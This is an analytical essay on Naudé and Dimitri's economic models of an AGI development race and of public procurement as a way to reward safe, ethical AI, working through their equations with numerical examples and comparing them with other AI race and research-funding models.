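# Naudé and Dimitri's models of public procurement as a way to steer AI toward safety

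## The problem of weak incentives and the proposal to use public purchasing

Public procurement is the process by which government bodies buy goods and services. The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri have proposed that governments use it, along with prizes for research results, to make developers of artificial intelligence (AI) invest in safety and ethics. A public buyer would direct its research money toward companies whose planned systems met its ethical requirements, giving companies a financial reason to meet them.

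### The authors and their papers

Dimitri is a professor of economics at the University of Siena. Naudé held posts at University College Cork and RWTH Aachen University when the two wrote their main paper on procurement. They developed the proposal in two stages, each with its own small mathematical model.

Naudé and Dimitri's first model describes a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across all kinds of problem. They published it as a working paper, *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), and then as an article in *AI & Society* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2019), which went online in April 2019 and appeared in the 2020 volume. They feared that teams in a hurry would produce an AGI hostile or indifferent to human welfare. They treat the race as a contest, which in economics is a competition where every entrant bears the cost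 of its effort, win or lose, and more effort improves its chance of winning.

Naudé and Dimitri's *Public Procurement and Innovation for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) models a single company deciding whether to develop an ethical AI system for a public buyer. They call this model complementary to their race article. In a footnote, they limit their scope to the short- and medium-term risks of narrow AI, meaning systems that work in one domain, such as credit scoring or reading medical scans. They deal mostly with unintended harm, such as biased decisions and accidents. The 2021 model therefore doesn't confirm their earlier conclusions about AGI. AGI is still relevant to their argument, because one of the reasons they give for companies neglecting ethics is the lure of winner-takes-all profits from developing it.

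Naudé and Dimitri included both models in a 2024 Cambridge University Press book written with Thomas Gries of the University of Paderborn. Chapter 7, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests*, presents the race model, and chapter 8, *Directing Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Diffusion*, presents the procurement model. Their tone had changed since the race article, which opened with an existential threat to humanity. In *An Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a post on the publisher's blog, Naudé, Gries and Dimitri wrote of "unrealistic anxiety" about AGI and worried that governments might regulate AI progress "to a standstill". Naudé and Dimitri had also preferred rewards to rules throughout the 2021 paper.

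### The argument, premise by premise

The case that Naudé and Dimitri make in 2021 comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments, international bodies and companies have already written ethical principles for AI.
2. Developers and users of AI lack strong incentives to follow those principles.
3. The market will not by itself direct innovation toward the AI that serves society best.
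4. Governments can reward a chosen direction of innovation through their purchasing, even before a product exists.
5. Governments can therefore use their purchasing to reward human-centered AI.

Naudé and Dimitri use "human-centered AI" to mean AI that is safe, fair, transparent, accountable and respectful of privacy. They draw on existing lists, including the principles that the G20 governments adopted in June 2019, and add that human-centered AI should also help make society fairer and encourage people to use the technology. Many such principles exist, and an EU agency counted more than 290 AI policy initiatives in member states between 2016 and 2020. It is still unclear whether a buyer can turn principles this broad into contract requirements and then check that they are met, a question discussed in the later section on specification and verification.

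Naudé and Dimitri rely on three earlier works to argue that incentives to make AI safe are weak. In a 2020 review of AI ethics, Thilo Hagendorff asked whether ethical guidelines affect what people in machine learning decide, and answered "No, most often not." Ryan Calo, a legal scholar, had offered a reason in 2017, writing that a handful of companies dominate the industry and prefer ethical standards to binding rules because "no tangible penalties attach to changing or disregarding ethics". In 2019, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield pointed to competition as another cause. A company that takes time over safety may lose to one that does not, so each may underinvest even if all would prefer a safer industry. Economists call this a collective action problem. The race model in the next section examines an extreme case of such competition.

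These three works do not all imply the same remedy. Calo holds that bad conduct carries no penalty, which would make a law with penalties the obvious answer. Naudé and Dimitri accept that regulation may be necessary but think it insufficient, because regulators would need to understand the technology in detail and tend to act late. They also concede that companies already have some incentive to build safe and ethical systems, which help them avoid costly mistakes. The premise is therefore that incentives are too weak. Nobody in this literature measures by how much, and the 2021 model assumes the weakness from the start.

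Naudé and Dimitri take their premise about the market from the economist Anton Korinek. Innovations have good and bad effects on people who neither make nor buy them, and prices do not capture those effects. There is therefore no theoretical reason to expect profit-seeking companies to choose the innovations that society needs most. Korinek claims only that the market *may* guide innovation in the wrong direction. Naudé and Dimitri fairly conclude that human-centered AI will not follow "automatically", but the lack of a guarantee is weaker grounds for intervention than a demonstrated failure would be.

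Naudé and Dimitri cite a 2020 estimate that more than 250,000 public authorities in the EU spend over €2 trillion a year on procurement. Most of this money buys things that already exist, but some goes to public procurement of innovation, which is aimed at goods or services that are new or do not exist yet. The European Commission's *Pre-commercial Procurement* (2007) credits government purchases of research and development (R&D) with the Internet Protocol, the Global Positioning System and key advances in semiconductors. It puts such purchases in the United States at $50 billion a year, 20 times the European amount. But in 2004 defence and space agencies accounted for about 90 percent of the American spending. The evidence mostly concerns military and space agencies that wanted better performance, and there is less of it on buyers who wanted fairness or privacy.

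Public purchasing rewards companies for building whatever the buyer wants, so Naudé and Dimitri's argument needs the buyer to be both willing and able to put ethics first. They argue that a public authority's requirements will be ethical as well as technical, in keeping with the mission of the state, and that AI bought this way would therefore avoid harm to society. Yet one of their own examples of successful steering is the Chinese government's contracts for facial recognition software, and they list intrusive surveillance among AI's dangers. They use their 2021 model to try to settle whether money offered on ethical terms would change a company's behavior. The evidence on past procurement shows how far buyers have shifted what firms build.

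Such rewards come in two forms. A developer receives a push payment whether or not the project succeeds, and a pull payment only if it does. Suppose that a regional hospital authority wants an AI system to spot early lung cancer on chest X-rays. The system should work equally well for all groups of patients, show radiologists why it flagged an image, and keep records private. The authority could promise a push payment of €2 million to help a company that cannot afford to begin. It could offer a further €3 million as a pull payment if the system works, which would give the company a reason to finish.

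### How pre-commercial procurement works

Naudé and Dimitri give more attention to pre-commercial procurement than to any other legal instrument. In this EU procedure, a public body buys competing R&D in phases, before any purchase of the final product. The European Commission set out the approach in 2007, and its staff document from the same day, *Example of a possible approach for procuring R&D services applying risk-benefit sharing*, describes a model procedure. Authorities may adapt it, for example by splitting a phase or by starting with prototypes where designs already exist.

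The hospital authority would begin with a market consultation. It would announce public sessions, explain its problem to anyone interested, and learn what suppliers already sell and what would take new research. The European Commission's *Guidance on Innovation Procurement* (2021) describes a European blockchain project in which more than 500 people took part in the consultation. The guidance also advises the authority to work out its business case, meaning the share of the innovation's expected value that it can afford to spend on development, given the risk of failure and the time involved.

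If a satisfactory X-ray system is already on sale, the procedure ends there, because pre-commercial procurement is for needs that no available product meets. This restriction could matter a good deal for AI, because the European Commission does not count integration, customisation or incremental adaptation of existing products as R&D. An authority that only wanted a supplier to tune an existing general-purpose model to its own X-rays would probably have to use another procedure. The Commission's *Types of innovation procurement support* lists one, public procurement of innovative solutions, for products that are close to the market or already sold in small quantities.

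The authority then issues an open call that sets out its need, its ethical requirements and the contract terms for all phases, and it selects several companies from those that respond. The staff document recommends fixed-price offers, under which the authority pays the planned cost of development and a company that runs over budget covers the excess.

In the Commission's illustration, five companies start the first phase, and each delivers a draft design, an assessment of the technology, and an estimate of costs and benefits. The hospital authority compares the drafts and keeps three companies, which build and demonstrate prototypes. At this point the authority could run every prototype on X-rays from different groups of patients to see whether the error rates differ. Two companies go on to the last phase, in which each produces a small test series for the hospital to try in its own radiology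 department. The Commission wants at least two companies to remain until the end so that the authority does not depend on a single supplier. The blockchain project budgeted for seven suppliers in the design phase, four in the prototype phase and three in final testing.

The hospital gets only a few test units of the system from this process. To equip all its sites, it must open a separate tender for the finished product, and any company may bid, including one that took no part in the research. The Commission keeps the two purchases apart because other firms may have developed something better in the meantime, and because a guaranteed order could amount to unlawful state aid. Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge that companies from the last phase will have some advantage in the tender but won't be certain to win it.

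The successive cuts suit their proposal because at each one the authority can drop a company that has neglected the ethical requirements, while the design is still easy to change. The procedure resembles a contest in this respect, but the authority pays the participants for their work, so even the losers recover some of their costs. The weak point is the final tender, the most valuable purchase, where the ethical requirements must still apply. If the hospital leaves them out or gives most of the weight to price, a cheaper outsider can win, and the companies that spent money on fairness and explanation will receive only their research fees.

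### Who owns the results, and the Innovation Partnership

Under the Commission's model, the companies keep the intellectual property they create. The authority may use the results free of charge and can require a company to license them to other suppliers on fair market terms. Rights may return to the authority if a company fails to exploit them within an agreed period. In exchange for keeping the rights, the companies charge less than they would for work that only the buyer could use. The European Commission reports that prices in pre-commercial procurements were on average 50% lower. The developer of the X-ray system could sell it to private clinics and to hospitals abroad, which is a large part of the incentive to participate.

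Naudé and Dimitri suggest that for ethical AI, an authority may prefer to keep the rights and compensate the company, so that it can control how the product spreads and is updated. This control matters because a machine-learning system that keeps learning from new data can drift away from the behavior the buyer approved. But the European Commission warns that exclusive ownership raises the price and removes companies' incentive to invest in further commercialisation. Naudé and Dimitri's own model leaves the rights with the company, which also keeps its income from the market. They do not work out what it would cost for the authority to keep the rights instead.

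Article 31 of the European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) created a second instrument, the Innovation Partnership, which combines development and purchase in one procedure. The hospital authority and one or more partners agree on a performance level and a maximum cost. If the X-ray system meets both, the hospital buys it without another tender. This makes a sale much more certain for the developer than pre-commercial procurement does, but it shuts out rivals who arrive late. The authority sets the terms on intellectual property in the procurement documents, and it can end the partnership after any phase if it has reserved the right to do so. Danish authorities did this with one of two partnerships for preventing dehydration in people over 65, when a consortium could not deliver a prototype that met the contract.

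Naudé and Dimitri also propose the Innovation Partnership as a fallback if pre-commercial procurement fails to make the invited firms work together. They want companies to cooperate on ethical AI because competition is part of what weakens safety. Article 31 gives this proposal little support. The partnership is between the buyer and each company, and where there are several partners, they conduct *separate* R&D. The authority may not reveal one partner's solutions to the others without that partner's consent.

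In September 2026, the European Commission proposed merging the EU's procurement directives into a single regulation, cutting the number of procedures from five to three, and introducing an "innovation procedure" for developing and buying solutions that are not yet on the market (The Brussels Times, *EU proposes overhaul of public procurement rules with €650m savings predicted*, 2026). The new procedure sounds similar to the Innovation Partnership. Pre-commercial procurement relies instead on an exemption for research services whose results the buyer does not keep to itself, so its future depends on whether the new regulation preserves that exemption.

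## The 2020 model of a race to build general AI

Naudé and Dimitri built their race model on an earlier one, in which teams give up safety to gain speed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the earlier model in a 2013 report, *Racing to the Precipice*, which became an *AI & Society* article in 2016. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

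The risk of disaster depends partly on how many teams compete and how much each would mind a rival's success. Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, that capabilities vary over a range as wide as the safety scale, and that each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The risk is then 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If there are only two teams and each minds a rival's success half as much, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

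More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more for winning than skimping on safety does. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, share discoveries and build trust. Naudé and Dimitri asked what governments could do through economic policy, including how they could reduce the number of teams and whether they should tax or nationalize AI.

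### Who enters the race

In Naudé and Dimitri's model, two teams each choose how much to invest in research. The team that builds AGI receives a prize whose value they set at 1. A team that fails receives nothing and still bears its costs. If a team invests x, then

chance of winning = a · x / (b + x + rival's x)

The number a is the highest chance of success that the team's technology and knowledge allow, however much it spends. The number b reflects the difficulty of the research. When b is above zero, even a team with no rival has a chance of success below a, though the chance gets closer to a as the team invests more. Each unit of investment costs c. Naudé and Dimitri use the same letters with different meanings in their 2021 model.

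Each team wants the highest possible chance of winning, and it stops investing only when spending more would make its expected profit negative. Expected profit is the chance of winning minus c · x, so the team invests until

a · x / (b + x + rival's x) = c · x

Dividing both sides by x and rearranging gives x = (a/c − b) − rival's x. Naudé and Dimitri call a/c − b the team's competition coefficient, ρ. A team invests ρ minus its rival's investment, and stays out of the race if the rival invests ρ or more.

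Suppose a leading team has a = 0.4, b = 1 and c = 0.1, so its coefficient is 0.4/0.1 − 1 = 3. A rival with weaker technology (a = 0.3, with the same b and c) has a coefficient of 2. If the leader invests 3, the rival cannot break even at any level of spending. If the rival started alone by investing 2, the leader would invest 1, the rival would cut back to 1, and the leader would go up to 2. The rival would then drop out, and the leader would go up to 3.

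In general, the team with the highest coefficient enters alone, invests ρ, and wins with probability a − bc (Proposition 1 in the article). In the example, this probability is 0.4 − 0.1, or 30 percent, which leaves a 70 percent chance that nobody builds AGI. The leader spends 0.3 for a 30 percent chance of a prize worth 1, so its expected profit is zero. If several teams tie for the highest coefficient, they can split the investment any way, but the total is still ρ.

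Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of competing teams is unlikely ever to be very large, because AGI is so hard to build. The proposition doesn't quite support this. Unless there is a tie, exactly one team enters whether AGI is hard or easy to build, except that none enters if it is hard enough. They also estimate that about half a dozen teams could seriously compete, which fits their claim that the number will be small but not a model in which only one enters.

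### A leader that wants profit

The result changes if the leader cares about profit. A profit-maximizing leader invests less, because its last units of spending cost more than the extra chance of winning is worth. In the example, it would invest only 1 if it were alone, which is below the rival's coefficient of 2, so the rival, which still cares only about winning, enters. In equilibrium, the leader invests 0.75 and the rival 1.25.

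The team with the weaker technology is now more likely to win, with a 12.5 percent chance against the leader's 10 percent. The chance that somebody builds AGI is 22.5 percent, down from 30 percent when the leader raced alone. A policy that reduced the number of teams could therefore make AGI more likely, depending on what the remaining team wanted.

Naudé and Dimitri contradict themselves when they describe this finding, their Proposition 2. Before presenting the model, they write that more teams compete if the leader aims for success rather than profit. When they explain the proposition, they write that fewer do, which agrees with the equations.

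### The four policies

Naudé and Dimitri think a ban on AGI research is infeasible. They propose a second prize, public procurement, a tax on AGI, and changes to patent law.

The second prize, which they also call an intermediate prize, would reward an AI that is advanced but not dominant. Suppose it is worth 0.4, and the leader's highest possible chance of winning only this prize is 0.5. The second prize then adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the reward the leader can hope for, so the leader invests as if a were 0.6, which gives a coefficient of 5. But the leader's technology has not improved, so its chance of building AGI is 0.4 × 5/6, or 33 percent. Naudé and Dimitri's formula uses the raised value of a and would give 50 percent. That must be a mistake, since no amount of investment can lift the chance above 40 percent.

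The government would tax the team that builds AGI at a rate that depends on how friendly it judges the AGI to be, with a rate of 100 percent for the least friendly AGI. A 50 percent tax halves the value of winning, so the leader's coefficient drops to 0.2/0.1 − 1 = 1. At rates of 75 percent or more, the leader invests nothing.

| Policy | Value that takes the place of a | Investment | Chance of AGI |
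|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 3 | 30% |
| Second prize worth 0.4 | 0.6 | 5 | 33% |
| 50% tax on AGI | 0.2 | 1 | 20% |
| 75% tax on AGI | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
| Second prize and 50% tax | 0.4 | 3 | 30% |

As the last row shows, the prize and the tax can cancel out. Naudé and Dimitri themselves note that a tax is equivalent to a second prize with a negative value. Yet they recommend using taxes and procurement together. They write that this would reduce the payoff from AGI and raise the R&D needed to compete, but in their equations a lower payoff leads to less R&D.

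Naudé gave another reason for the tax in an article carried by UNU-MERIT, a research institute in Maastricht. He argued that a high enough rate would amount to nationalization, so firms would avoid cutting corners "for fear of losing their product to the state". This is plausible if firms can choose how friendly to make their AGI, but in the model they cannot. Collecting the tax could also be difficult. Naudé and Dimitri mention tax havens and the need for global coordination, which they think is not yet acute because only a handful of countries do most advanced AI research. They don't discuss how a government would tax a company that had just acquired what they call a potentially world-dominating technology.

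Their patent proposal is the least developed. An AGI could make inventions, and if patents protected them, the first company to build an AGI would gain even more. Naudé and Dimitri expect this to draw more teams into the race but leave modeling the effect to future research.

### The missing link between investment and safety

An intermediate prize would make AGI more likely, and Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge in *‘Artificial general intelligence’, economic development and public policy* that it would also make public control more urgent. They still favor the prize as a way to reduce the danger of AGI because they expect more investment to improve the AGI's quality. They also hope it would raise the amount a team must spend to compete, so that fewer teams could afford to take part. Both aims come from Armstrong and colleagues, who found that fewer teams usually meant less risk, and that teams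 skimped less on safety when capability counted for more.

I don't think this reasoning works, and the trouble starts with the number of teams.

The model has a single entrant with or without the second prize, so the prize cannot reduce the number of teams competing. Spending also differs from the importance of capability, which Armstrong and colleagues treated as a feature of the technology that policy could do little to change. Most importantly, teams in Naudé and Dimitri's model never choose a level of safety, and their investment only raises their chance of building AGI.

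Naudé and Dimitri therefore argue for procurement separately from the model. A public buyer could require constraints on an AGI's design, such as limited autonomy or no goals of its own, and could ask developers to test it first in a virtual world. It could also pay for complementary inventions, including technology that enhances human intelligence. They suggest that a coalition of governments such as the EU should lead the development of AGI, and they accept that this would essentially mean nationalizing it. These proposals may have merit, but the model provides no evidence about whether they would work.

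The equations allow one way for a prize to improve safety, which Naudé and Dimitri do not explore. Suppose the leader in the example is careless, its weaker rival is careful, and a public buyer offers the second prize only to careful teams. The prize raises the rival's coefficient from 2 to 4, above the leader's 3, so the careful team races alone. The chance of AGI falls to 24 percent, and any AGI comes from the careful team. But the buyer would have to know which team was careful before AGI existed. It would also need a lot of money, because the prize changes who enters only if it is worth more than a fifth of the value of AGI.

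### Models in which speed competes with safety

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a choice that Naudé and Dimitri left out: whether developers follow safety precautions, which cost money and slow them down. If skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed and creates a risk of disaster between 50 and 83 percent, unsafe developers win out even though society would do better with safe development. Han and colleagues found that rewarding safe developers could in some cases speed up development while keeping it safe, whereas punishing unsafe ones could hold back innovation. In their model, other developers give these rewards, and only after seeing a rival act safely.

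In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share of them into speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Competition can also slow firms down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that some firms may delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments.

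In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. UChicago Harris (2026) reports that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, since each can then spend on both speed and safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This gives some backing to Naudé and Dimitri's wish for fewer, better-funded teams, provided that the number is limited before funding increases. Pre-commercial procurement could undermine that limit, because the buyer pays several companies to compete and some of them might not otherwise have entered. A public project that puts safety before speed looks more promising, because private firms respond to it by becoming more cautious.

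In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much of the labs' speed comes from the contest between them. In the model, the labs choose only their speed, and the share of computing power they devote to safety is fixed. Going faster is dangerous because it leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. In the main scenario, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research that maximized their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 percent.

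This gap arises because the labs compete for commercial leadership and because each bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. Removing the competition first closes 91 percent of the gap, but removing it second closes only 39 percent, for an average of 65 percent. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the average falls to 44 percent. These figures are illustrative, because Gan chose the strength of the competition to make the labs race at an assumed speed.

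Because the contest has such a large effect, it matters what a public prize rewards. In Gan's model, the risk is 49 percent when the prize for leadership makes up a quarter of the industry's value, 75 percent when it makes up half, and 81 percent when it makes up three quarters. A public prize for arriving first would increase the risk. A payment to every lab that met a safety standard, whenever it finished, would make leadership matter less and so slow the race. But Gan's formula implies that cutting leadership's share from half to a quarter this way would take payments equal to the entire value of the industry.

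Buying more safety work would, on its own, have a modest effect. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the labs respond by racing faster, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. If the labs also face a common limit on research, it falls to 4 percent. A contract that slowed a single lab would also have a modest effect. If one lab slows to the pace of the common limit, its rivals slow only partway, and the risk falls to 57 percent.

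A public buyer might do more good by letting labs see what their rivals are doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms decide when to stop advancing a technology that could destroy them both. Once the risk is high enough relative to the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if the other does. Both stop if each can see immediately that the other has stopped, but if they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. Inspection rights in a procurement contract could help them find out sooner. Those rights would need careful limits, because Armstrong and colleagues found that teams usually take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are.

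## The 2021 model of a company bidding for public funding

Dimitri first developed the ideas behind the procurement model in work on neglected diseases, which companies do little research on because the patients are too poor or too few to make a treatment profitable. Dimitri (2012), in *R&D Incentives for Neglected Diseases*, asks how a sponsor could change that. In his example, a drug company can invest nothing, $0.2 billion, $0.4 billion or $0.6 billion, which gives it a 0, 50, 66 or 85 percent chance of finding a treatment. A treatment would earn it $0.3 billion. The company does no research because even the smallest project loses money on average, with an expected return of $0.15 billion on an investment of $0.2 billion.

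The sponsor has a budget of $1.2 billion. The table gives the company's expected profit, in billions of dollars, for each way of offering the money.

| Sponsor's offer | No research | Invest 0.2 | Invest 0.4 | Invest 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.34 |
| 1.2 up front (push) | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.2 on success (pull) | 0 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 up front, 1.0 on success | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

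The push payment adds the same amount to every option, so the company takes the money and still does no research. The pull payment makes success worth five times as much, so the company invests the maximum. It also invests the maximum under the mixed offer and makes a slightly higher profit.

Dimitri calls the mix more efficient because the sponsor shares the risk of failure. But the company in this model cares only about its average profit, and it does the same research under both offers. Its extra $0.03 billion comes entirely from the sponsor, which pays $0.2 billion even when the research fails. Sharing risk would matter more to a company that could not survive a loss.

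A push payment works if the sponsor can check what the company spends and ties the payment to that spending. In this example, refunding 74 percent of the company's costs would be enough to get the maximum research and would cost about $0.44 billion. A pull payment just large enough to do the same would cost about $0.72 billion on average. Dimitri concludes that co-funded push programs are generally more efficient than pure pull programs.

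Others have found it harder to choose between push and pull funding. Maurer (2006), in *Incentives for research on neglected diseases*, points out that sponsors have to offer a premium for pull funding because companies may doubt they will be paid, and that sponsors often overpay because they know little about how large a reward to offer. Matthey and Hollis (2024), in *Pull me*, find that theory does not settle the question. Rich countries rely on pull funding for drugs that their own patients need, while donors fund research on neglected diseases almost entirely by push. Push funding lets the funder choose who receives the money, which is useful to a buyer that cares how a company works. Pull funding can encourage companies to race, and Matthey and Hollis warn that racing drug companies may run trials too short to reveal safety problems.

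### The company without public money

Naudé and Dimitri kept the fixed push and pull payments for their 2021 model and left out the refund of costs. They also let the company invest any amount, C. If the project succeeds, the company earns private revenue R from the market, so

expected profit = R · π(C) − C

where π(C) is the chance of success. In their main example,

π(C) = a · (1 − exp(−b · C))

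Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, a is the limit that the chance of success approaches as spending grows, and b measures how quickly it approaches that limit.

The first euro of research raises the chance of success by ab, which is worth abR to the company. If abR is below 1, the first euro loses money, and since later euros raise the chance by less, the company invests nothing. If abR is above 1, the company invests log(abR)/b, where log is the natural logarithm.

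Suppose that a company could develop the hospital authority's X-ray system, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.05, and with all amounts in millions of euros. Then ab = 0.04, and the company needs private revenue of more than 25. If it expects only 20, its first euro of research brings back 80 cents, so it drops the project.

The baseline is an odd starting point for an argument about ethics. Naudé and Dimitri set out to explain why companies skimp on safety and fairness, but the company in their baseline builds nothing because the project is unprofitable.

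### The contract

The authority now offers a contract. It funds the company with probability θ(e), which is zero if the ethical level e is zero and approaches 1 as e rises. Each unit of e costs the company c. A funded company receives p on top of its private revenue if the project succeeds, and only a smaller payment, q, if it fails. If the authority turns it down, the company spends nothing and earns nothing. Its expected profit is therefore

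θ(e) · [π(C + ce) · (R + p − q) + q − C − ce]

The payment q works as a push, since a funded company gets at least that much whatever happens. The difference p − q works as a pull, and it raises the value of success from R to R + p − q. For a given ethical level, the company's best total investment is

C + ce = log(ab(R + p − q)) / b

With R = 20, a pull payment of €3 million, as in the earlier hospital example, would bring the value of success only to 23, still short of the 25 that the company needs. Larger payments give these results:

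| Pull payment, p − q (€ million) | Total investment (€ million) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 30 | 13.9 | 40% |
| 80 | 27.7 | 60% |
| 180 | 41.6 | 70% |

Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the authority can always find a pull payment large enough to start the project, and that only the difference between p and q affects how much the company invests. They call this difference a co-funding term, because a company that would otherwise have stayed out always invests less than p − q. The public share is larger than "co-funding" suggests, since with p − q = 30 and q = 5, the authority pays a funded company €17 million on average for €13.9 million of work.

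Naudé and Dimitri do not discuss the problems described below. They come from working through the equations with the same numbers.

### Ethics as a substitute for research

The chance of success in the contract depends on C + ce, so a euro spent on ethics raises it as much as a euro spent on engineering, but only spending on ethics also improves the chance of funding. A company that chooses both amounts will therefore spend its whole budget on ethics. Naudé and Dimitri mention that the company would weigh the benefits of a higher ethical level against its cost, but they do not solve for the level it would choose.

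Suppose that q = 5, that a unit of ethics costs €1 million, and that θ(e) = 1 − exp(−0.1e), so that ten units give a 63 percent chance of funding. The formula gives a total investment of 13.9. Once the company has put all of that into ethics, investing slightly more barely reduces its profit and still improves its chance of funding, so it raises its investment to 18.4. It then has an 84 percent chance of funding and, if funded, a 48 percent chance of success. The company would thus be trying to develop a system for finding lung tumors by spending only on fairness checks, explanations and privacy protection, and nothing on engineering.

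The fix is to make the chance of success, π(C), depend only on technical research, while the company still pays for both research and ethics. The company then spends 13.9 on research whatever its ethical level, and it faces a real trade-off over ethics, which improves its chance of funding but reduces its profit if funded. The table keeps p − q at 30 and varies q. Amounts are again in millions of euros.

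| q | p | Technical research | Ethics | Chance of funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 13.9 | 2.8 | 25% |
| 5 | 35 | 13.9 | 4.9 | 39% |
| 10 | 40 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 49% |

The push payment now makes funding more valuable, so the company will spend more on ethics to get it. As Naudé and Dimitri say, the payment does nothing for technical research. An authority that looked only at p − q would overlook the effect on ethics spending.

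A push payment alone would work badly, though. If the authority paid €5 million regardless of the outcome, the company would spend about €2.4 million on ethics, do no technical research, and keep the rest. Pre-commercial procurement partly guards against this by requiring designs and prototypes at each phase.

In the repaired model, rewarding ethics by degrees also seems wasteful. With q = 5, a funded company expects to make €11.1 million before it pays for ethics. The authority could require a company to spend at least €11 million on ethics to get funding, and the company would still accept. The authority would then get more than twice the ethics for the same payments. But it would need a good idea of the company's costs and prospects, because a minimum set slightly too high would end the project.

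### Companies that would build the system anyway

A company with a large market can still expect a profit if the authority turns it down. Suppose the X-ray system would bring in €1 billion, so R = 1,000. Without public money, the company invests €73.8 million, has a 78 percent chance of success, and expects a profit of about €706 million.

With the same contract as before (p − q = 30 and q = 5), the company invests only 0.6 more. Its expected profit before any separate spending on ethics is 735. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, it would lose all of this without funding. In fact its profit would fall only to 706, a loss of about 28. The authority would pay it roughly the same amount on average, so the contract buys hardly any additional research.

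This limits how much the authority can get a company to spend on ethics. In the repaired model, a company that stood to lose 735 would spend €42.5 million on ethics, while a company that can go ahead alone would spend €10.3 million. No condition could make the latter spend much more than €28 million. The authority can still change how such a company builds its system, but it has to pay roughly what the change costs.

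Lach, Neeman and Schankerman (2021), in *Government Financing of R&D*, study how a government should finance risky research by start-ups when it cannot tell which projects are likely to succeed. Public money is costly to raise, so they want it to go to projects that would benefit society but private investors would turn down. They call this "targeting the middle", because investors already fund the most promising projects and the least promising are not worth funding.

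When the company's effort is not in question, they prefer a loan with a very high interest rate that requires almost no money from the entrepreneur. The company repays the loan only if it succeeds, so a company with a promising project and willing investors has little reason to apply. Naudé and Dimitri's contract instead pays a bonus on success and lets the company keep its private revenue, so it is worth most to the companies most likely to succeed without it. A buyer trying to improve the ethics of existing products may have good reason to pay such companies, but this is a different aim from getting neglected projects started.

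### Rivals, budgets and benefits to society

The equations include no competitors, although Naudé and Dimitri describe the company as competing for funding. Each company's chance of funding depends only on its own ethical level, and can approach 1 however ethical its rivals are. But if the authority can afford only one project, two companies cannot both have a chance close to 1.

The model can include competition if the authority funds only one company and each company's chance of winning is its share of the total ethical level the companies offer. In the repaired example with q = 5, two identical companies would each promise €3.7 million of ethics, and five would each promise €5 million. Companies would promise more ethics as the number of rivals grew, whereas in many of the race models more rivals reduce safety. The results differ because companies here compete on ethics itself, and only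 the winner has to pay for it.

In *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, Che, Iossa and Rey (2020) analyze a fuller version of the buyer's problem. The buyer cannot observe how much effort innovators make, but it later sees how valuable their innovations are. Several firms could turn the chosen innovation into a product, and each knows its own costs better than the buyer does. The buyer wants the best value for its money and cannot run a loss.

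Che and colleagues find that the buyer should reward innovators mainly through the follow-on contract, favoring an innovator in the later tender if the innovation is valuable enough and putting it at a disadvantage if not. The buyer should add a cash prize only for especially valuable innovations, and never split that prize. Chile and South Korea do something similar by giving bonus points in tenders to firms that proposed innovative projects. Naudé and Dimitri's contract offers only cash. If the hospital authority gave bonus points to companies whose prototypes treated all groups of patients equally well, it would also reduce the risk that a cheaper outsider wins the final tender.

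The 2021 model also doesn't measure whether the project is worth the public money. In the repaired example with q = 5, the company spends €18.7 million on research and ethics for a 40 percent chance of earning €20 million. To justify the cost, a working system would have to bring patients and the public another €27 million in benefits. If raising each euro of tax costs the economy an extra 30 cents, that figure rises to about €40 million. An early cancer detector could easily be worth that much, but the model's recommended contract would be the same for a system worth nothing to the public.

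The model's result also depends on the authority being able to observe e. If the authority cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, a company's chance of being funded no longer depends on its ethics, and in the repaired model the company spends nothing on ethics. Dimitri considered this problem for research spending in 2012 and recommended fixed payments where a sponsor could not verify what a company spent. Elsewhere in their paper, Naudé and Dimitri discuss how to verify ethical claims, but the model assumes that the authority sees the ethical level without error or expense.

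### The case for a simple model

Naudé and Dimitri call their contract "admittedly simple" and present the model as a framework for showing that public money can encourage human-centered AI. In the 2012 paper, Dimitri defended this kind of modeling as a way to understand the main forces at work without explaining every case. This is reasonable, because a model can leave out the details of a real hospital and still show that conditions attached to money can change what a company does.

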